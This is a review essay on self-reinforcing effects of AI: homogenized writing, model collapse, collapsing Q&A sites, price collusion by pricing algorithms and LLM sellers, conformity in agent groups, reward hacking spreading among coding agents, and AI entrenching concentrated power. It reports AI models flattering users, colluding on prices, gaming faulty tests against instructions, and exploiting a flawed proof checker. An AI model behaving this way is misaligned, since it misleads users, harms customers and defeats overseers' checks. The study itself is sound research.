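Experiments provide clearer evidence that models make people's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked people to write eight-sentence stories and offered some of them story ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories by people who received ideas more creative, but these stories also resembled each other more. The same seems to be happening outside the laboratory. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models leave the core content of people's writing intact but make its style more uniform.

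At least two experiments have tested whether a language model's effects last after people stop using it. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 61 students did creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for everyday objects. Half used ChatGPT for five days, and then everyone worked without it. The ChatGPT users were more creative with its help, but they lost this advantage as soon as they lost access. Their ideas, however, remained more alike. The average similarity between their ideas rose from 0.35 before the experiment to 0.39 a month later, while in the other group it fell from 0.36 to 0.33.

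This is the best evidence so far that homogenization can outlast the use of a model, but it is limited. The final test had only one task, listing uses for a sponge. The similarity scores also come from overlapping pairs of ideas from just 61 people, so they are less independent than they look.

A larger experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), found no homogenization. In it, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. These students wrote essays that were no more alike than the other students' essays, and they scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. The few students who had let the AI do the writing submitted better essays at first, but their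 advantage was gone a week later. The two studies' results may differ because an essay based on assigned reading leaves less room for variety than a list of uses for a sponge.

Neither experiment included the second half of the loop, in which new models train on what people write. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated that half and found that language became least varied when everyone shared one model that kept learning from their writing, and stayed most varied when each writer had a personalized model. Qiu and colleagues doubt that personalization would prevent lock-in, because it replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both claims can be true, since people can differ from one another while each becomes more set in their views.

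Flattery is one way language models could lock in beliefs. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In a later experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more, and were more likely to want to use it again.

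If companies train models on users' ratings, the models will become more flattering. One person's ratings also affect the advice everyone else gets. But Cheng and colleagues measured attitudes only right after the conversation, so we don't know whether participants still felt as sure of themselves a month later. A company could also break this feedback loop by no longer rewarding flattery in training, which requires no coordination among users.

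### When models train on their own output

The loop can also degrade the models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as a decline in performance when successive models train on increasing amounts of AI-generated data. Suppose one text in 100 mentions a rare bird, and each new model trains on 100 texts written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of the first new model's training texts mentions the bird, and then no later model can learn about it. Rare ideas tend to disappear before common ones, so the output gradually becomes less varied.

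Keeping the original data largely prevents models from degrading as they train on earlier models' output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares replacing the old data with each new model's output and adding that output to the old data. Suppose each model only has to learn an average, and each batch of texts introduces random error with a variance of 1. If each batch replaces the last, the variance reaches 100 after 100 generations. When the batches accumulate instead, the hundredth makes up only 1% of the data and adds just 0.0001 to the variance, which never exceeds 1.65 in total.

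*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that the harm persists unless the AI-generated share of the data shrinks to almost nothing. This finding and the previous one can both be right, because the paper compares mixed data with the same amount of purely human data. In the example, 100 batches of human text would reduce the variance to 0.01, far below 1.65. Old human data keep the errors from growing without limit, but AI-generated text is a poor substitute for new human text. *Position* (2025) adds that no fixed minimum share of human data is needed. When data accumulate, the error stays bounded even as that share falls toward zero.

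*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) supports this view. It proves, for a simple statistical model, that collapse is inevitable if AI-generated data completely replace real data, but finds that it is no longer inevitable if even 1% of the data remain real. A company can also reverse collapse by retraining on the original data, as long as someone has kept them. However, old data contain nothing about a programming language invented last year, so models still need people to keep publishing what they learn.

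### The decline of Stack Overflow

Programmers used to do much of this on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site. They posted 207,204 questions there in March 2014. The total for July 2026 was more than 99% lower, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

The number of questions on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and many users blamed hostile moderation. It fell by about 8% a year between 2018 and 2022, then by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared the site with similar ones where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute, including its Russian and Chinese counterparts, and estimated that ChatGPT reduced posts by 16% in its first months. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), Del Rio-Chanona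 and colleagues (2024) later estimated a fall of 25% within six months.

Reddit shows no sign of a similar early decline. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities where people seek information with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the first group rose by about 5% relative to the second, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. They also repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as those in earlier studies, because posting trends in different kinds of communities were already diverging. This casts doubt on the early estimates for Stack Overflow, but gradual divergence can hardly explain the site's near-disappearance since.

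The easiest questions have declined the most. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that basic questions about the programming language Python fell from about 33% to 7% of the total in the three years after ChatGPT's release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The paper concludes that complex knowledge persists, but the total has shrunk greatly. If the same shares applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions would have fallen by nearly 90%, from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to 1,800 in December 2025.

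A question-and-answer site that has emptied could stay empty even if chatbots disappeared, because people ask where they expect answers and experts go where there are questions. Nobody has been able to test this, since programmers still have chatbots. The question counts don't show whether programmers now know less. Programmers can still read the site's 24 million old questions, and many may be learning more from a chatbot than they did from strangers on the site.

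### When could shared knowledge collapse?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives the most developed theory of how a loss of shared knowledge could sustain itself. In its model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as a patient's symptoms. People make an effort to learn mainly for their own benefit, but their effort also adds a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. When AI advises them on their own situation, they make less effort. General knowledge then declines, which makes effort less worthwhile for the next generation.

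This feedback can create a trap only if people's effort responds strongly to its rewards. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, there is only one stable state. Better AI lowers the level of general knowledge in that state, but knowledge recovers if the AI is withdrawn. If effort falls by more than 4% and the AI's accuracy is below a critical level, there are three steady states. Zero knowledge and a high level of knowledge are both stable, and the third is a threshold between them. Above the critical accuracy, zero knowledge is the only steady state.

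The number 4 comes from the case where little general knowledge is left. Knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so maintaining it takes effort. When the stock is small, the effort needed is proportional to the square of the stock, so halving the stock cuts the needed effort to a quarter. If the response is 6% for each 1%, halving the stock cuts people's actual effort to an eighth, which is too little to maintain it. If the response is 2%, their effort falls only by half, and knowledge recovers.

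A simplified version with a response of 6% shows what this means for policy. Let X be general knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and let next period's level be

next X = Y / (1 + Y), where Y = X + kG(X)⁶.

G(X) is the chance that people get the general part of a decision right, and k is 50 without AI and lower when AI advice discourages effort.

| Effort lost to AI, at a given level of knowledge | k | Threshold | High-knowledge state |
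|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| 40% | 30 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 60% | 20 | none | none |

Suppose very accurate AI cuts effort by 60% and general knowledge starts to fall from 0.79. If the government notices only when knowledge has reached 0.15, and limits the AI so that it cuts effort by 40%, knowledge keeps falling because it is below 0.19. A complete ban would still work, since knowledge is above 0.09, the level below which even a permanent ban would not bring it back. Once knowledge had recovered past 0.19, the government could replace the ban with the milder limit. Acemoglu and colleagues derive a similar two-stage policy, with a temporary moratorium followed by a permanent cap on accuracy.

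This is a true trap with hysteresis, but so far it has been shown only in theory. Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis purely theoretical, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to the reward for learning. The trap requires a response above 4% for each 1%, which is large, since a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by more than a third. Contractor and Reyes's experiment cannot settle whether effort responds this strongly, because both groups of students had the same time to study and little else to do with it. In another model, from *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), AI help crowds out exploration, and there are again two stable states and a threshold, so the result does not depend on one set of equations.

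The basic version of the theory also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That is already false in mathematics, where computers can check new results. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some general knowledge, knowledge no longer falls to zero, although better AI advice still lowers it. The danger is therefore greater in fields where answers are hard to check and people learn mostly from each other's experience.

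In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model makes its choices separately, with no older people to teach the young. Robbins argues that including them would change the conclusions about stability. Teachers could preserve knowledge through a period when few young people choose to learn it, but only if enough teachers remain when the young want to learn again.

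## Can groups of AI agents settle into bad norms?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out a series of actions with little human direction. Researchers can rerun a group of agents as often as they like, whereas nobody can rerun the decline of Stack Overflow without chatbots. They can start identical groups from different points, add a chosen number of disruptive agents, then remove them and see whether the group recovers.

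Researchers can also edit an agent's plans. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) rewound simulated markets to an early period, replaced one seller's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran the markets from there. Prices were substantially higher, so the sentence had an effect. A survey of human managers could show only that high prices are correlated with talk of price wars.

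### Algorithms that punish price cuts

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week when both charge a high price and 6 when both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns 14 that week and the other earns 2. But if the rival responds by charging the low price for the next two weeks, the seller that cut its price first earns 14 + 6 + 6 = 26 over the three weeks instead of 30. Sellers who expect that response keep their prices high. Sellers who expect low prices forever keep theirs low, because raising a price alone would reduce earnings from 6 to 2. The market therefore has two equilibria, and the high-price one is better for sellers but worse for customers.

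Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple algorithms using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, learn to keep prices high. Each algorithm kept a running estimate of how profitable each of 15 prices would be, given the two sellers' prices in the previous period. It usually chose the price with the best estimate and sometimes tried a random one. The two sellers ended up with 70–90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made, though nobody had programmed the algorithms to collude and they could not communicate.

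The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. The first seller lost 3–4% of its profits. After a small forced cut, both sellers dropped their prices further, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to their usual level. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, set almost competitive prices.

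Later simulations had more mixed results. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) found algorithms that seemed to simply return to their usual price after a shock. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more than half of price cuts were still profitable for most of the training period, though usually by less than 1%. Algorithms that had learned to punish price cuts tended to keep doing so.

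In Calvano and colleagues' market, prices returned to the same high level from all 225 possible starting points in 92% of sessions, so a regulator who forced prices down temporarily would achieve nothing lasting. Restarting with untrained algorithms would not help much either, because they nearly always learned to charge high prices. Low prices are an equilibrium in theory, but these algorithms hardly ever found it, so in practice the market behaves more like one with a single bad steady state than like a trap.

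That applies once the algorithms have stopped experimenting. If they never stop, they move in and out of high prices, and *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) shows that the share of time they charge high prices depends on how well collusion withstands the experimenting. A survey, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), reports little evidence that many firms use Q-learning to set prices, and describes one experiment in which collusion broke down when trained algorithms moved to a new market.

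### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used sudden changes in a station's behavior, such as how often it changed its prices and how fast it reacted to rivals, to infer whether it had adopted the software.

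Adoption raised profit margins by about 15% on average, according to a summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. In areas with only two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. (The lower figures people also quote, 9% overall and 28% where both of two stations adopted, come from an earlier working paper by Assad.) Where every station had adopted, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise, which is consistent with sellers punishing price cuts.

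Stations used the software throughout, so the study cannot show whether high margins would continue without it. To find out, researchers would need to follow areas where stations later stopped using it.

### Sellers that run on language models

Language models reach high prices much faster than Calvano and colleagues' algorithms, which typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods. In Fish and colleagues' markets, which lasted only 300 periods, pairs of sellers running on GPT-4 settled on prices above the competitive level, and some made nearly as much as a monopoly would. Sellers charged less when their instructions mentioned selling more by undercutting than when the instructions stressed profit, but prices were above the competitive level in both cases. Fish and colleagues report the same pattern with GPT-5.2 in the latest version of their paper, from August 2026.

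Collusion between language models is easier to disrupt than these results suggest. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" sellers were told to maximize long-term profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
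| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |

A difference in model size did not help customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

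How a firm sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Most standard learning algorithms end up near the competitive price in this market. Language models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices, and set a new price every period, could keep prices high. Models that saw a summary of their own profits, and only occasionally revised their pricing plan, moved toward the competitive price. Some mixed markets never settled, because one agent kept returning to a high price and the other kept undercutting it.

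Because these outcomes arose under different conditions, they are not evidence of a trap.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Conventions are a simpler case, because everyone in the group does better by matching the others. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports an experiment in which groups of 24 language-model agents played a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see only its own last five turns, and its instructions never mentioned a wider group. Even so, whole groups agreed on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested.

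The groups favored certain letters even when the individual agents did not. Given a choice between Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 began by picking each about half the time. The bias came from how they reacted to failed matches. An agent that had played M and then Q, without a match either time, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, also without a match, chose Q next in only 45%. M therefore became slightly more common, so agents who chose it matched more often, which made it more common still. A developer who tested the agents one at a time, before they had any history, would have seen no bias.

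The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. In an experiment with people, it was about 25%. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one even without the added agents.

Group size affects how much chance determines which norm a group adopts. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that small groups starting with no history could settle on either of two words, but above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same one. This size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

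*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that the models may have read about naming games during training and be reproducing a known result. The original team's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that these groups do organize themselves, in ways that depend on the model. The dispute matters less for whether a group can get stuck in a norm, because agents that had learned to conform from their training data would be just as hard to shift.

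### Groups that stay flipped

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) pushed groups of AI agents away from their usual opinion, then removed the push and observed what the groups did. This test is very hard to run on a human society.

Each group had 50 agents running on the same model and two opposing opinions, A and B. At each step, the researchers told one agent what all the others thought and asked for its own view. The agents had no memory. Let m be the share who support A minus the share who support B. The chance that an agent chooses A was close to

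½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

where β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own leaning toward A.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time, so support for A grows. If only 30% support A, an agent chooses it 23% of the time, and support shrinks. Support settles at 99% if it starts above about 40%, and at 3% if it starts below. If h rises above 0.27, the lower stable state disappears, and the group moves to A even from unanimous support for B.

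The experiments matched this theory well. One question was whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex. Groups running on Google's Gemma 3 always moved toward self-identification when they started evenly split, but nearly always settled on biological sex when 90% of agents favored it at the start. Adding 35 agents that never changed their position also switched a group's view, and the group didn't switch back after those agents left. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, 225 such agents shifted the group only while they were present. When the researchers gradually raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents, the gender question produced a clear hysteresis loop.

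So groups of agents can have true traps, and a model can be trapped on one question but not another. Of about 100 opinion pairs, more than 60% fell in the two-state region for Gemma and about 30% for ChatGPT. But 35 agents is a large push for a group of 50. The agents also had no information except each other's opinions, whereas agents at work usually get some feedback from the task. And the flipped state is long-lived rather than permanent, because chance could eventually undo it in a group this small.

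### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments in which about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems. One test in each problem was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents to report such problems and forbade them to write code just to satisfy a test. Among agents working alone, 7% wrote such code anyway.

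In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' work, which labeled any program that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Labeling cheats as rejected reduced cheating but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. When the warning came afterward, 82% of agents still cheated. Cheating rates differed greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

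Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Of agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. But 11% is about 21 agents per network, and the planted cheater had only six neighbors, so most early cheaters must have started on their own. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

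Cheating spread quickly, but it may not be a stable equilibrium. The networks ran for only a few rounds, and the planted cheater was present throughout, so nobody knows at what level cheating would have settled or whether it would have declined if the cheater had left.

In the team experiments, GPT-4.1 agents cheated 9% of the time when the record showed no accepted cheat, 86% when it showed one and 94% when it showed three. If four agents decide independently, an honest team has roughly a 69% chance of getting through a round without a cheat, so its honesty would last about three rounds on average. Once all four are cheating, the chance that none of them cheats in the next round is about 1 in 77,000. Cheating, unlike honesty, is therefore close to a steady state here, but only while a faulty test keeps accepting cheats. Repairing the test would remove the reason to cheat.

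The habit carried over to new tasks mainly within a single conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The norm depended mostly on the text the agents could see. Vaid leaves open whether the norm would last if accepted cheats entered a shared memory or the data used to train later models.

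Shared memory can spread cheating quickly. Google DeepMind researchers gave 100 agents a set of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove, and one agent found a flaw in the proof checker. According to tbreak, fake solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes, while other agents audited the fakes and complained.

### What a reset can undo

Restarting a group helps it escape a bad norm when the norm depends on the group's recent history. In Vaid's experiments, starting a new conversation removes most of the carry-over. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, a flipped group would return to its usual opinion if restarted from an even split. Restarting does little when almost every starting point leads to the same outcome, as with Q-learning sellers or very large groups playing the naming game.

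Replacing agents one at a time is even less effective. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no memory, so each was in effect a newcomer at every step, yet they kept the norm going by following the majority. In the example with a threshold at 40%, an operator would have to reset more than a third of the group at once. Switching to a different model might work better, since groups running on Llama 3.1 had no second stable state on the gender question.

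Retraining can remove the bad equilibrium itself. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) adds a penalty to the learning rule so that high prices sustained by threats are no longer an equilibrium. Retraining even one seller's algorithm may help detect collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) argues that collusion depends on algorithms learning at the same time, and bases a test for collusion on this.

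All of this is easy in a laboratory, where nothing else depends on the agents. In a company, code that passed by cheating may already be part of other software, and restarting the agents does not remove it. The owners may also want to keep the bad norm. A petrol station whose pricing software has raised its margins has no reason to retrain it, and Clark and Ershov point out that most countries' competition laws do not cover algorithms that arrive at high prices without an agreement.

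Anthropic expects some institutions to mix people and agents and others to consist only of agents, but today's institutions rely on oversight at human speed. An organization that no longer has staff who can do the work may be unable to stop all its agents at once. It would then have to replace them gradually, which gives each new agent time to pick up the old norm from the remaining agents.

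## Could AI entrench concentrated power?

A government that ran largely on AI agents would need fewer soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so it would have less reason to keep them content. Some researchers fear that people could permanently lose their influence over governments and companies in this way. Good evidence supports part of this argument. In China, security agencies buy facial recognition after protests, and the technology then seems to make protests less common. The evidence that the loss of influence would be permanent is much weaker.

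### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to seize power. In its account, institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, and that we overlook it because institutions have always needed people.

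The evidence for this starting point is historical. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers built schools and extended political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic rule and became democracies about two generations later. That fits the argument, but much else changed in both places over the same period.

AI then weakens the need for people. A company that has a person check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival countries. People's influence could shrink even before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams work faster but their output reflects the AI's values more than the people's, a growing share of important work will drift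 away from what people want.

Losses in the economy, culture and politics could then reinforce one another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and profit more. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. Trying to fix one system can also weaken another. If wages disappear and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI, people will depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes.

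These links exist, but the outcome depends on how strong they are, which nobody has measured. Suppose AI directly reduces people's influence by 10% in each of the three areas, and every point they lose in one area takes away another 0.2 points in each of the other two. The losses settle at about 17% in each area. If the spillover is 0.4 points, they settle at 50%. In both cases, people would eventually regain all their influence if the direct effect disappeared. Above 0.5 points, the losses keep growing until people have no influence left, and removing the direct effect no longer helps.

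There is no direct evidence for the last step, in which the loss becomes effectively irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people are permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. People who have little say in their country but could still organize, strike or vote out the government do not meet that condition.

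If AI does nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, they may lose their leverage whatever their starting position. Much of the argument is about this case, which isn't a trap in the strict sense because the only stable state would be a bad one. People would then need lasting rules that keep institutions answerable to them, rather than a one-off push.

A true trap is more likely while people can still compete with AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to invest less in skills that they think AI will soon replace. Suppose AI does a task for $100, a trained worker does it for $90, and an untrained worker, who is slower, does it for $130. If people expect to be hired, they train, and companies hire them. If they expect automation, they don't train, and companies buy the AI. Both outcomes are stable at the same prices. But if the AI's price falls to $50, companies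 will automate the task whatever people expect.

### The falling labor share

Workers in the United States are receiving a smaller share of national income. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026). Kulveit and colleagues cite a share of about 60%, which they describe as stable for over a century. That figure comes from a different data series that also counts self-employment earnings, so the two figures don't show a ten-percentage-point fall.

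Gradual disempowerment would lower labor's share of income, but so would an investment boom that raises profits for a few years. Even if AI is responsible, companies are still using it, so the trend cannot show what would happen to labor's share if they stopped. There would be evidence of a trap if the share stayed low long after the cause of its decline had gone, or if similar economies with the same technology settled at very different levels.

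A lower labor share of income doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. If an economy doubles in size while labor's share falls from 60% to 50%, workers' total income rises by two-thirds. They might still lose bargaining power, which researchers would have to measure separately, for example by tracking whether strikes still win concessions and governments still respond to what workers want.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

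The best-documented loop between AI and political power is in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly 3 million government contracts and the software releases of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies.

Security agencies bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. When a prefecture (roughly a large city and its surroundings) had about 18 more incidents in a quarter, its police and other security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts for the technology in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that the agencies were responding to it.

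Beraja and colleagues used the weather to check that the unrest caused the purchases. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunder and rain affects whether people in a particular place also protest. Unrest predicted from the weather led to about 1.2 or 1.3 extra contracts, an even larger effect. The agencies also bought more surveillance cameras. A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the recruits had desk jobs. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI can reduce a government's need for people.

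Showing that facial recognition reduces protest is harder because places with more unrest buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest rose in different places when the weather favored it. Where security agencies had accumulated one standard deviation more of the technology, the weather's effect was about a quarter smaller. Facial recognition combined with cameras had a larger effect, while cameras alone had none. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies made no significant difference, so the result is probably not due to governments that like new technology also running calmer places. Still, this is the least certain link in the loop, since the margin of error is about as large as the effect.

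The companies benefited too. In the two years after a company won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about 10 more software products, an increase of nearly half, and about five of these were for commercial customers. These companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting AI than companies whose first contract in a similar place came from another kind of agency.

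Beraja and colleagues suggest that the result could be a stable equilibrium in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases improve the AI. In their data, unrest leads to purchases, but purchases reduce unrest, so a calmer prefecture has less reason to buy and this part of the process limits itself. For the process to reinforce itself, the companies' new software must make later policing more effective or help the regime in some other way, and the study did not measure whether it does.

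They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI. They add that autocracies can discourage innovation in other ways, such as by seizing companies' property, and that this could break the cycle. China was an autocracy long before it had facial recognition, so the data can't show that the technology moved the country into a different equilibrium. It would help to know whether protests returned where agencies stopped using facial recognition.

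### What oil-rich countries can tell us

Some governments already need little from their citizens because they live mainly on income from a resource, usually oil, rather than on taxing people's work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that AI will give governments and large companies similar incentives once it can replace most workers.

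Drago and Laine argue that powerful organizations invest in people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that builds a school gets some of its money back when the pupils grow up and pay taxes. If nearly all its revenue comes from AI companies, the school is only a cost. People without wages also have less money to organize and make demands. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

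They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil eventually runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need human soldiers and officials. AI might remove both limits.

However, oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which also compares AI to oil, states that most people in Oman live in abject poverty, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

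Eibl and Hertog think that rulers' policies reflect the threats they see to their own survival. If so, a government that has oil and doesn't depend on people's work can still be threatened by their anger, and some governments spend on welfare to stay in power. Facial recognition could weaken the leverage people still have through protest. For people in such countries, AI's effect on protest could therefore matter more than its effect on wages.

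Oman also shows that people can become much better off without gaining political influence. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a similar outcome, in which people live well but have less and less say over what happens. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet even basic needs.

### Does oil harm democracy?

Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after adjusting for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that these countries might have been authoritarian for other reasons. They instead followed countries over time, using data from as early as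 1800, and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect of oil changed in the 1970s. Foreign companies had taken much of the profit until many governments took control of their oil industries in that decade. Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered transitions to democracy from then on.

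If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money. A government would face the incentives of a rentier state only if it captured much of the profit from AI, for instance through taxes. If a few companies kept the profit, they would no longer need the public, and the government might depend on those companies instead of on the public.

Haber and Menaldo's result is compatible with a trap. Suppose an oil boom entrenches a dictator who then survives a long slump in oil prices. The country is a dictatorship whether oil income is high or low, so after the boom there is little relationship between oil income and dictatorship. This kind of hysteresis would make the effect of oil harder to detect with their method, but their findings aren't evidence that it occurs.

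Research on oil also provides more evidence about how dictatorships survive than about how democracies fail. In a 2015 review, Ross concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. If countries with the same kind of income keep the political system they started with, there might be two stable states. But Norway and Equatorial Guinea differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show whether there are.

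### Could AI remove the usual ways out?

Dictatorships usually end sooner or later, and some researchers think advanced AI could change that. For some time, no one defended the idea in detail. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI might produce societies that stay the same for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, on his blog Cold Takes, he listed this among the weakest points of his case and called his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy."

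Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a more thorough case in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). Rulers die, their successors want different things, and generals and officials sometimes refuse orders or stage coups. AI systems don't age, and their owners can store exact copies of them. If a later version pursued different goals, the regime could compare it with the original and restore the old one. Copies of a loyal system could also staff the army, the police and the courts, so no human official would be in a position to disobey.

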